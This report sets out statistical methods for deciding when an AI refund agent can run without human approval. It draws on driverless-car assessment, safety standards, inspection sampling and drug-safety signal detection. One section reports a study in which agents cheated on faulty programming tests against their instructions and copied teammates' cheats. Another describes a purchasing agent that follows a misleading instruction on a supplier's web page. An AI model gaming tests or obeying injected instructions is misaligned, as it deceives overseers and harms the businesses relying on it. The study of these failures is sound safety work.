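The starting belief has a large effect. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how many miles a driverless car must drive without a death to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. A standard calculation with no prior belief gives 275 million. Conservative inference needs only 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than people, and 476 million if the assessor starts out 10% confident. No number of miles without a death will support a rate below the one in the starting belief. The worst prior also depends on the question, so the prior that is worst for a confidence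 bound may give an optimistic estimate of the average rate.

### Clean records from another context

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, extend the method to a record from elsewhere. Their example is a driverless car that has run without failure in a city's winter and will now run there in summer. The car stays the same, and the unit of exposure is a scenario, a short sequence of events on the road. X_A is the failure rate in winter and X_B the rate in summer. The assessor holds three beliefs:

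P(X_A ≤ 1 in 10,000) = 0.8

P(X_B ≤ 1 in 10,000) = 0.8

P(X_B ≤ X_A) = 0.9

The third is the belief that summer is no worse than winter. The researchers support the 90% figure by noting that difficult scenarios, such as rain in poor light, fall from 14% of driving to 9% from winter to summer, but getting from those percentages to 90% is a judgment.

The assessor wants to be confident that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844 with 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. They estimate these winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

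More winter driving would add little, because of the 10% belief that summer is worse. In the worst case, the car never fails in winter but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 scenarios in summer, and failure-free winter driving is no evidence against that. It can only make it less likely that the car is unsafe in both seasons, so it adds little once that is already very unlikely.

The published confidence figures appear too high. Without a winter record, only the belief about summer matters, and the formula above gives 0.827 for 200 clean scenarios, compared with the reported 0.844. With 1,000 winter scenarios, the following prior satisfies all three beliefs and gives 0.847:

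| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Never fails | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |

A guaranteed minimum can't be higher than the result from any prior that the beliefs allow. The second row is far-fetched, but changing its winter rate to just above 1 in 10,000 still gives only 0.864. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so the source of the difference is unclear, but the leveling-off doesn't depend on it.

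For the refund company, being sure that its refunds are no riskier than the other retailers' matters more than the length of their records. If it held the same three beliefs and were certain of this, adding the five retailers' 5,000 clean refunds to its own 50 would raise its confidence from 80.7% to 99.7%. If it were 90% sure, its confidence would be at most 81.5%.

Even a 1% doubt about whether a safety record carries over to a new setting can add millions of test miles. In the driverless-car study, Zhao, Salako and colleagues also considered a car that had driven 69 million clean miles in one city and was moving to another. The car needs no new miles if the assessor is certain that the second city is no worse, 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and 170 million if 80% sure. The last figure is more than the car needed in the first city because the assessor no longer has a separate belief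 about safety in the new city and relies on the comparison alone. A very long record from the first city can eventually reduce confidence in the second, because it suggests that the first city is exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for the second to be worse.

### The "proven in use" argument

Engineers were debating when reliability records from one setting could be used in another long before AI agents existed. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, allows a "proven in use" argument, in which an existing component's service history supports its use in a new system. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, defend such arguments under strict conditions. The old and new environments must be similar, and someone must record every failure and all the time in use. If the supplier fixes a bug, the corrected version usually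 counts as a different component.

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) think that similarity is too weak a test. They require the distribution of inputs to be identical and the detection of failures to be perfect. In their example, a rare command that never appears in the service history switches a program into maintenance mode, where it stops doing its normal job. If the new system occasionally sends that command, the program will fail there even though its inputs otherwise match the old ones.

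*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) describes an imaginary temperature sensor that has run for half a million hours without a failure. An assessor accepts its use in a new plant as "sufficiently similar" to its earlier use, which is the wording in the 2010 edition of the standard. But the new plant regularly reaches temperatures that the earlier plants reached only just before shutting down, and the sensor fails there about once every two weeks.

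Two real cases support the critics. In one, the Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4. Its first flight failed in 1996 because the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, which produced a number the software couldn't handle. Schäbe and Braband assume that the software had worked on all 116 Ariane 4 missions. That record would support an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than about 2.5%, and it included no flight like Ariane 5's.

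The other case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its faults had been there from the start but appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence within eight seconds, which operators became fast enough to do with practice. Staff and customers who grow used to a refund agent may likewise start asking for things that its early record doesn't cover.

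Ladkin and Littlewood's test would bar the refund company from ever using another retailer's record, because no two shops' customers send identical messages. The "sufficiently similar" test would let it use almost any retailer's record. Conservative inference falls between the two, but the company must defend a figure for how sure it is that its own context is no worse than the other retailer's. The standard's guidance is changing. Genorma's catalog entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a third edition with a revised annex on "proven in use". Voting closed on 13 November 2026.

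### After an update

An update changes the agent but not the refunds. The company can keep the old version's record, give it less weight or drop it. The Waymo data showed that leaving out the effect of a version can badly distort a forecast.

The company should drop the old record for any kind of failure that the old version couldn't have caused. If an update lets the agent change customers' bank details, 10,000 clean refunds from before the update provide no evidence about mistakes with bank details. A new underlying model is also a strong reason to start a new record, at least for severe failures. If the company only rewords an instruction, it may be enough to give the old record less weight.

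The reliability record of some parts of a system can still apply after other parts change. Ladkin describes a supplier that rewrites a faulty logging module and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, after checking that the two don't interfere with each other. A retailer could likewise keep the record of a filter that blocks payments above $500, provided the updated agent doesn't send it new kinds of request.

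To discount a record, statisticians use a power prior. Suppose the old version failed on 20 of 2,000 refunds and the new one has failed on 1 of 300. The company chooses a number a between 0 and 1 and raises the old record's part of Bayes' rule to that power:

[p^20 × (1 − p)^1,980]^a × p × (1 − p)^299

The exponents multiply, so with a = 0.2, the old record counts as 4 failures in 400 refunds. Ignoring any other prior, the estimated failure rate is then 5/700, or 0.71%. It would be 0.91% if the old record counted in full and 0.33% if the company dropped it.

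The discount makes the old record count for less, but the record still pulls the estimate towards 1%, even if the new version is much worse. The company should choose the value of a before it sees the new results, ideally based on how much previous updates changed the failure rate. A fixed discount also works badly for very long records. At a = 0.2, a million old refunds would count as 200,000 and outweigh anything the new version did. Partial pooling avoids this if the company treats the versions as a group, because the old versions then count for at most s tasks, however long their records are.

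Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that when a company fixes a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count. With a flat prior, their example requires 4,602 requests without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one failed. If the failure came at request 1,000, a company that restarts needs another 4,602 requests without a failure, while one that keeps its record needs another 8,229.

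Before switching versions, the company could also run its old refunds through the new version, including every refund that went wrong. This test would give some evidence that the new version is no worse, but it would miss any fault that the old cases don't trigger.

### Failures that come together

All these calculations treat each task as a separate test. But agents built on the same model share its flaws, and they may all change at once when the provider updates it. Engineers call failures with a shared origin common-cause failures. For example, an agent that mishandles 29 February could fail at every retailer on the same day after years of clean records.

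Suppose that the outcomes of any two tasks have a correlation of r. The variance of the observed failure rate is then

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)r]

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent tasks would give. That number is the effective exposure:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.001 between failures, 10,000 tasks count as about 909 independent tasks. A correlation this small would be hard to notice. If 1% of refunds fail, knowing that one failed raises the chance that another given refund also failed from 1% to 1.1%.

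| Clean tasks | Effective exposure at r = 0.001 | Upper bound if independent | Upper bound at r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 10,000 | 909 | 0.03% | 0.33% |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 0.0003% | 0.30% |

Effective exposure cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1,000 here. Correlation therefore barely reduces the effective exposure of a short local record, but it can remove most of the exposure in a large pooled one. The bounds are rough, because the formula describes the variance of a failure rate and assumes the same correlation between every pair of tasks. The correlation is probably higher between tasks run on the same day or by the same version. It is also impossible to estimate r from a record without failures.

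Partial pooling can also mislead when organizations share a flaw. If five retailers have similar failure rates because they run the same model, the estimated spread between them is small and s is large, so a newcomer's estimate relies heavily on their average. That average may describe the current version well, but it is weak evidence about a flaw that none of the five has triggered yet, because for such a flaw the five records are close to a single test of the model.

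Ordinary software can also fail in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022) give several reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*: difficult inputs may arrive together, one failure may corrupt the program's memory and cause the next, or conditions may steadily worsen. They found that a record without failures sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few. This is probably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

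Their companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), shows that a small doubt about independence can, in the worst case, make a very long clean record weaker evidence than a shorter one. In the extreme case of dependence, tests either all pass or all fail. A system with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, whatever its length. If an assessor assigns a probability of only 5% to tests passing or failing together, the worst-case confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 first rises as clean tests accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero. A very long clean record starts to look like the result of easy tests or of a checker that misses failures. The refund company could add harder cases and plant known errors to see whether its reviewers find them.

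Agents can also copy failures from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, those that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. For one model, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated.

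The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread this way in ordinary work. Agents at separate companies could copy one another only if they shared a memory or a library of past cases.

Starting each task afresh seems to reduce cheating. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. This is another reason to open a new session for every refund. A retailer whose agents read each other's work should report which refunds shared a memory, so that others can estimate how many separate tests its reliability record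 contains.

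## Turning the estimate into an autonomy decision

The refund company now has several estimates of how often its agent fails. To decide whether people should keep approving every refund, it also needs to consider what their approval costs and how much loss it prevents.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that reviewing a refund costs c, reviewers catch a share k of the agent's failures, and each failure that gets past them costs L. If the agent fails at a rate p, review prevents an average loss of pkL per refund. The company should drop review when that is less than c, which means when

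p < c/(kL)

If c is $2, k is 0.8 and L is $160, the threshold is 2/128, or about 1.6%. If a bad refund costs $500 instead of $160, the threshold is 0.5%.

| Estimate after 50 clean refunds | Expected failure rate | Loss prevented per refund at L = $160 | Decision at L = $160 | Decision at L = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own record only, flat prior | 1.9% | $2.46 | Keep review | Keep review |
| Partial pooling, s = 100 | 1.3% | $1.71 | Drop review | Keep review |
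| Partial pooling, s = 500 | 1.8% | $2.33 | Keep review | Keep review |

At $160, the other retailers' records change the decision only if s is below about 180. They are consistent with values of s from 25 to 400, so they don't show whether it is. A mistake this close to the threshold costs little. If the company drops review and the true rate is 1.8%, it loses 33 cents a refund, or about $800 a year at ten refunds a working day. At $500, pooling doesn't change the decision.

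Factories have long used a similar rule. The statistician W. Edwards Deming divided the cost of inspecting a part by the cost of letting a defective one through. If the share of defective parts is above that ratio, the factory inspects every part, and if it is below, the factory inspects none. In 1985, Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases and found that practice followed Deming's rule. In some of them, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. The rule assumes that someone is monitoring the process continuously, which is no longer true when a company stops looking at its agent's refunds.

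The catch rate, k, is easy to overestimate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes limits on AI that writes and tests software, argues that having reviewers approve every action at high volume makes them complacent and catches fewer failures than auditing a sample. If the company's reviewers, like Anthropic's testers, refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the threshold would be 9.2%, which would be a reason to improve the review rather than to trust the agent.

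*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the approval queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, and capping each reviewer's workload. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimate of k is 0.8, with a 95% range of 0.56 to 0.94. The threshold could then be from 1.3% to 2.2%, a range that covers all three estimates in the table. Missed errors also weaken the local record. If reviewers caught only 80% of failures during the trial, the 50 clean refunds count as about 40, and the pooled estimate rises from 1.3% to 1.4%.

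The rule treats each failure as a separate loss, but an unreviewed mistake can repeat. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a purchasing agent that reads a misleading instruction on a supplier's web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. They write the cost per action as

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the harm that review would prevent per action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, the best choice is again all or nothing. Otherwise, when h is less than c, the best unreviewed share is (c − h)/(2βh), capped at 100%. With h at $1.71, the refund company can drop review completely only if β is below about 0.09. If β is 1.5, the value in the book's illustrations, the company should leave only 6% of refunds unreviewed. Darapaneni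 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these numbers for a real deployment. Their model still gives a good reason to keep checking a sample when the simple rule would end review, because a sample can reveal a mistake that is repeating.

Many tasks have several steps, and a person doesn't have to approve every one. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds up the cost of human decisions and the penalty for autonomous errors over every step of a case, weighted by how often cases reach that step. If approving one step doesn't change the later ones, the company can apply the break-even rule to each step separately. It might let the agent look up orders without approval but require approval for the payment.

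### When the average is not enough

The table compares the threshold with the average of the posterior, even though the pooled upper bound is 3.1%, well above 1.6%. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue for using the average. Someone choosing between two buses should take the one more likely to arrive on time, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because they have to take one of them. Their medical example is a model that would spare about nine in 100 men an unnecessary prostate biopsy. A study of 600 patients can show that the model is probably better than biopsying everyone. A study would need about 20,000 patients for the confidence interval to exclude harm, and doctors would keep using the worse option in the meantime.

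This argument is persuasive for ordinary refunds. Ten bad refunds cost ten times as much as one, so the expected loss depends only on the average failure rate. Uncertainty still matters, but mainly for judging whether the company should collect more data before deciding.

If the company required an upper bound below 1.6%, it would have to wait for 203 clean refunds, 153 more than it has. At the pooled estimate, reviewing 153 more refunds costs about $45 more than it saves. Those refunds have about a 32% chance of including three or more failures, which would push the estimate back above the threshold. The option to keep reviewing in those cases is worth about 23 cents per later refund, averaged over all possible results. The longer trial therefore pays for itself after about 200 more refunds, or four weeks.

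Health economists call this gain the expected value of sample information. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies the same reasoning to medical trials, which should continue only while the expected gain from more data exceeds the cost. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, distinguishes between approving a treatment while researchers collect more data and withholding approval until they have it. Withholding makes more sense when approval would be hard or costly to reverse. The refund company can reinstate review in a day, so it could reasonably remove review while it collects more data or keep review until it has the data.

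An upper bound should replace the average when the harm is irreversible. A company can recover from a series of $160 mistakes and change its policy, but it can't restore a deleted customer archive or take back medical details sent to the wrong person. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time could still have a good average.

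When the agent's failures harm third parties, the company should at least include their losses in L. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because customers haven't agreed to bear a risk so that the company can save $2 a refund. It would be fairer to promise them a limit on the failure rate and to show with high confidence that the agent meets it.

A regulator may also set the standard. The US federal sampling rules in *7 CFR Part 43* allow a nominal 10% chance of accepting a batch that doesn't meet requirements. Applied to refunds with a limit of 1.6%, such a standard would require 147 clean cases, regardless of the company's own opinion of the average.

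Severe failures can reverse the decision even when nobody has seen one. Suppose a $20,000 payment to a stranger is possible, and reviewers would catch 80% of such payments. The combined record of 5,050 refunds contains none, and the estimated rate is about 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000, depending on which of the three "neutral" priors is used. Preventing these payments would be worth $3.17, $1.58 or $0.32 per refund. Even the smallest figure, added to the $1.71 from ordinary failures, brings the total to just over $2, so review should stay. It would take about 24,000 clean refunds to prove that the severe rate is below its own threshold of 1 in 8,000. Enforcing a hard limit on payment size outside the agent would take much less work.

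### Should other companies' records count?

AWS comes close to holding that only local evidence should count. It starts every new agent at the lowest tier "regardless of test performance", and a good record elsewhere wouldn't change that. The best argument for this position is that the deployment determines much of the risk. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 695 documented incidents and finds that what users can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how the deployer configured the agent as well as on the model. Yu and colleagues found similar evidence in hospitals, where records from two dissimilar institutions barely helped to predict results at a third.

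A company that ignores outside data still relies on an outside assumption, because it has to choose a prior. The local-only estimate of 1.9% comes from a flat prior. With the Jeffreys prior, the same 50 refunds give an estimate of 1.0%, which favors dropping review. Other retailers' five audited records of the same agent are surely a better basis for the decision than a statistical convention. With several hundred local refunds, the choice of prior would matter much less, and the case for using only local data would be much stronger.

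Awais and Rehman recommend that hospitals validate each outside tool for reading scans locally before use and monitor it afterwards. They reject both "blind transplantation" of outside tools and hospitals building everything themselves. They write about software, but partial pooling applies the same idea to outside failure records. Ou similarly suggests starting an approval system from public safety judgments and adjusting it based on the local supervisor's decisions.

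This position fits the earlier results best, at least for common failures. Partial pooling predicted Waymo's crashes in a new city far better than a single rate for all cities did. The position's weak point is its claim that local evidence will override a bad prior. A short trial often doesn't reveal that the prior is bad, so the company has to keep checking after the trial. For severe failures, outside records add little unless the company is nearly certain that its own context is no worse than those the records come from.

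The remaining option is a shared certificate that largely replaces local trials. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) suggests certification or registration for highly autonomous agents, though it doesn't propose replacing local trials. It cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which requires self-driving cars to be officially authorized before they use the roads. The argument for certification is strongest for small deployers. A shop with ten refunds a day would need more than six years to collect 24,000 clean ones, and it makes little sense for a thousand shops to repeat the same tests. A certifier could also stage rare events, such as a payment system timing out halfway through a refund.

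A certificate can't replace the whole local trial. With the sepsis model, an alert threshold that suited one hospital would have missed too many cases at another. An update can also make a certificate out of date within months. Certification suits features that stay the same everywhere, such as a payment limit that the agent can't change or a working emergency stop. A failure rate for refunds depends too much on each shop's policy and records to be certified. It would be sensible to certify the common features, use pooled records as the starting estimate for ordinary failures, and test locally whatever the shop has customized.

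### From approval to autonomy in steps

The company should write down c, k, L and the resulting threshold before it sees anyone else's data. Otherwise a manager who wants to drop review can find a reason to lower L. With L at $200, the threshold is 1.25%, just below the pooled estimate, so lowering L to $160 is enough to change the answer. The company should also decide in advance which outside records qualify and which values of s it will try.

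The company then runs a local trial in which the agent proposes refunds and people approve them. Some cases should also go to a second person who hasn't seen the agent's answer, so the company learns how much its reviewers miss. If the result is below the threshold, the company can widen the agent's autonomy in steps, perhaps starting with ordinary returns under $50. Rabanser and colleagues propose minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot into full use, with stricter requirements for agents that work alone. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the best candidates for more autonomy are reversible actions that the company can check with an independent method whose accuracy it has measured.

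Once actions no longer need approval, the company should check a random sample of them. In Ou's simulation, software that queried only doubtful cases stopped querying a type of action once its confidence was high, so it couldn't detect a later change. Choosing the same number of queries at random did slightly better, although the difference was noisy.

Manufacturers have a ready-made scheme for this. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge. An inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction, and returns to checking everything after finding a defect. If the company samples 10% of refunds and inspectors miss nothing, the share it ends up reviewing in the long run depends on the agent's failure rate:

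| True failure rate | Share reviewed, 50 clean refunds to qualify | Share reviewed, 200 clean refunds to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 23% |
| 1.3% | 18% | 62% |
| 4% | 46% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 96% | Nearly 100% |

The plan adjusts the amount of review without anyone estimating a failure rate. But with a qualifying run of 50, more than half the refunds handled by an agent that fails 4% of the time, far above the break-even rate, would still go unreviewed. With a run of 200, the company would review most of the work of an agent that is good enough. As one remedy, the company could combine the longer run with the variant in *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* that resumes full inspection only after a set number of defects, so that a good agent doesn't lose its autonomy over one failed refund.

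Events other than failures should also trigger a return to approval. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US defense standard, also ends sampling when the product's configuration changes or production stops for more than three working days. For an agent, a new model, instruction or tool would count as a change of configuration. If inspectors find a critical defect in a sample, the standard requires them to go back and check everything since the last good item. The refund company could do the same after a severe error, since the agent may have made the same error earlier.

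Failures may also come in clusters, which supports returning an agent to review soon after it fails. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that models that took an agent's earlier errors into account predicted later ones better than models that didn't. They used coding sessions from five software projects and 950 runs of a benchmark. The analysis was exploratory, and the 78 coding sessions set aside for testing contained only 52 errors. Their method for deciding when to hand control back and forth has worked only in simulation, but it applies a penalty for each handover, and a company's method should too. AWS avoids constant switching by requiring a score five points higher to enter a tier than to stay in it.

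A rollback plan has to cover both the software and its permissions. AWS's scheme demotes the agent and reinstalls the last stable version when safety falls below its minimum. It also saves the system's state before each action, which helps people undo mistakes, and has an emergency stop that blocks every tool. None of this recovers money that has already left the account, so the company might hold automatic refunds for a day before paying them.

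### How shared evidence can mislead

Companies can copy one another's confidence without sharing any evidence. Suppose one retailer stops reviewing an AI agent's refunds after finding no errors in 50 of them, and four others follow its example. A sixth sees all five trusting the agent and assumes that each has tested it, when the evidence is still only 50 refunds. Economists call this herding. It can sustain itself, because companies that have stopped reviewing find fewer failures and have less to report.

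Adding up pooled estimates can cause a subtler version of the same mistake, because each estimate includes the prior. After its trial, the refund company's posterior is equivalent to two failures in 150 tasks, but 100 of those tasks come from the prior. If five newcomers each published such a figure, the sum would be 750 tasks, of which 500 would be the same 100 counted five times. Companies should therefore share their raw counts of tasks and failures, and say separately what they decided and why.

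Records from closely supervised agents can also make unsupervised ones look safe. If the records leave out errors that reviewers caught, the recorded failure rate could be 0.4% when the true rate is 2%, which is above the 1.6% threshold. Logging corrections as failures fixes the count, but supervision may also affect which cases the agent handles. Staff may keep the hardest cases for themselves, and dishonest customers may try more once they learn that no person is looking. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found every type of failure at both of the autonomy levels it compared, but they differed in how far they reached and whether anyone could undo them. L may therefore rise when review ends, even if p doesn't. The most useful outside record would come from a retailer that already lets the agent pay refunds alone and audits a random sample afterwards.

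The opposite problem is that every company may wait for another to go first, because the company that runs a trial bears the burden of it while the results help all the others. In the refund example, a company gains less by waiting than it might expect. If s is 100, the other retailers' records are worth about 100 of the company's own refunds, however many refunds they cover, and the company could review 100 itself in ten working days. Waiting is more tempting for severe failures, because no small company can collect enough evidence alone. Several retailers could agree to start at the same time, each with a different type of refund, and share their counts.

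### Who remains responsible

Using another company's record doesn't make that company responsible for the result. Under the law of negligence, anyone whose actions could foreseeably harm others must take reasonable care, and Interface expects courts to apply this principle to AI agents. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund.

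When a car is driving itself, British law moves responsibility from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer. An Interface brief says liability for agents should also shift towards developers as users lose control, but not completely. As of April 2025, agents had no authorization system equivalent to the one for self-driving cars, so the brief gives deployers a larger duty to choose an agent carefully. It also warns that if less control always meant less liability, companies would have a reason to deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly.

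The law may limit autonomy for some decisions, whatever the agent's failure rate. Darapaneni and colleagues cite Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal effects on people, and treat such decisions as always requiring human review.

Outside records could help or hurt a deployer in court. A company that compared its context with other retailers', set its threshold in advance and kept auditing would have good evidence of reasonable care. But if a company knew the same agent had failed 4.1% of the time at another retailer and dropped review without investigating why, it would struggle to argue that its own failures were unforeseeable.

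## What drug safety monitoring can and cannot learn from reports

Drug regulators have pooled evidence from many organizations for more than half a century. Trials before approval usually involve too few patients to reveal rare side effects, so once a medicine is on sale, regulators collect reports of suspected harm from clinicians, patients and drug companies. This is part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm. The databases of these reports are known as spontaneous reporting systems because most reports come from people who happened to notice a problem. They have helped to uncover serious harms, but they can't show how often a drug causes harm, just as a list of bad refunds can't show how often an agent fails.

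### Who reports and who assesses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long collected reports in FAERS, its Adverse Event Reporting System. In March 2026, the FDA began replacing FAERS and several other databases with a single platform called AEMS. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance for the EU. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs VigiBase for the World Health Organization and gathers reports from national systems in more than 160 countries.

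Adding up the reports in drug safety databases would count many patients more than once. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, counted 42.4 million reports in VigiBase and 26.3 million in FAERS at the end of 2025. After they removed duplicates, about 11.1 million reports appeared in both. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), EudraVigilance held 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases, because some reports are follow-ups to earlier ones.

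In the United States, doctors and patients report adverse events voluntarily, but drug companies must. The federal rule on *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* gives a company 15 days to report any event that is serious and not listed on the drug's label. The company reports other events every quarter for three years after approval, then once a year. It can lose approval for the drug if it fails to report or keep records. The rule covers any harm after someone takes the drug, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. A report is not an admission of fault, which removes one reason to withhold it.

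FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* lists four things every valid report needs: an identifiable patient, a suspect drug, an adverse event and an identifiable reporter. A full report adds the dose, dates, lot number and other medicines. It also records whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when the patient started again.

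In the EU, EMA and national agencies screen the reports and send confirmed signals to an expert committee. EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, and EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals. The committee assessed 60 signals from EMA and the national agencies and recommended new product information for 26 of them.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Nobody could find patterns by reading millions of reports, so software first looks for drugs that are reported unusually often with a particular reaction. Regulators call this disproportionality analysis. Suppose liver failure appears in 20 of the 1,000 reports that name drug X and in 200 of the 99,000 reports that name other drugs. Liver failure is then about ten times as common in the reports on drug X.

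| | Mention liver failure | Mention only other reactions | All reports | Share with liver failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 | 0.20% |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other. In a white paper on data mining, the FDA gives it as

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/1,000)/(200/99,000) = 9.9

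The share of reports that mention liver failure is therefore 9.9 times as high for drug X as for other drugs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.3 to 15.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a drug and a reaction as a signal if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and at least five reports mention the pair, and drug X and liver failure easily meet both conditions.

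A signal is a reason to investigate, but it isn't a failure rate, because neither the 1,000 nor the 99,000 is a number of patients. If 20,000 people took drug X, 20 cases would be a rate of one in 1,000, and if 20 million took it, the rate would be one in a million, but the PRR would be 9.9 either way.

The ratio can also change when the risk doesn't. If another 1,000 people report headaches from drug X, liver failure falls to 1% of the drug's reports and the PRR drops to about 5.

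A similar calculation for agents could tell a retailer which failures to test for, but not how often they happen.

Reports of serious harm can still justify acting before anyone knows how often the harm occurs. EMA suspended the use of Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine, in older people while it investigated 17 serious events, two of them fatal, in people aged 62 to 89, according to the trade news service Citeline. EMA says EudraVigilance played a central role in the 2025 assessment.

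### Shrinking ratios that rest on few reports

With thousands of drugs and thousands of reactions, some rare drug-reaction pairs will be reported by coincidence and produce very large ratios. The Gamma-Poisson shrinker reduces these ratios by pulling those based on few reports towards the average. William DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) introduced the method, and the FDA uses a later version for routine monitoring.

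The method starts from the number of reports that would mention both the drug and the reaction if the two were unrelated. For drug X, this expected number, E, is the drug's share of all reports multiplied by the number of liver failure reports: 1,000/100,000 × 220 = 2.2. The observed number, N, is 20, so the ratio N/E is 9.1. This is slightly below the PRR because the comparison now includes drug X's own reports.

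The model treats N as a count from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, with an average of λE. Here λ is the true ratio, and it has a prior from the Gamma family of curves, which covers the positive numbers. With a Gamma(α, β) prior, the estimate of λ is

(N + α)/(E + β) = [E/(E + β)] × (N/E) + [β/(E + β)] × (α/β)

This is the partial pooling formula for failure rates, with the expected number of reports replacing the number of tasks, and the prior average (α/β) replacing the group's average.

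Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, illustrate the effect with α and β both set to 0.5 and a pair that has one report against 0.01 expected. Drug X can go through the same calculation:

| Pair | Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Weight on own ratio | Shrunk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single surprising report | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2% | 2.9 |
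| Drug X and liver failure | 20 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 81% | 7.6 |

Shrinkage reverses the order, so drug X now has a higher ratio than the single report. The full method uses a mixture of two Gamma curves, one for the many pairs with no real association and one for the few with a real association. It estimates both curves from the whole database, much as the refund company estimated s from the other retailers. Tan and colleagues apply a rule from a commercial guide that flags a pair when there is at least a 95% probability that its true ratio is above 2.

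Shrinkage can go too far. In US reports, developmental delay appeared with the opioid oxycodone 3,831 times against about 42 expected, a ratio of 91. A newer method that Tan and colleagues use reduced this to less than 25, which they present as protection against inflated ratios. But with so many reports, chance would move the ratio by only a few percent, so the reduction probably comes from a prior that gives little probability to ratios near 91. There may be other reasons to distrust the 91, such as many reports from the same lawsuit, but a model that uses only counts can't detect them.

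The shrinkage method has found real problems. In the 2010–11 flu season, it flagged seizures with fever in young children who had received the vaccine Fluzone. The FDA describes this as the first vaccine safety signal that the method detected by itself. FDA staff had set the threshold and the comparisons in advance, so they did not simply pick out the most striking of thousands of ratios afterward.

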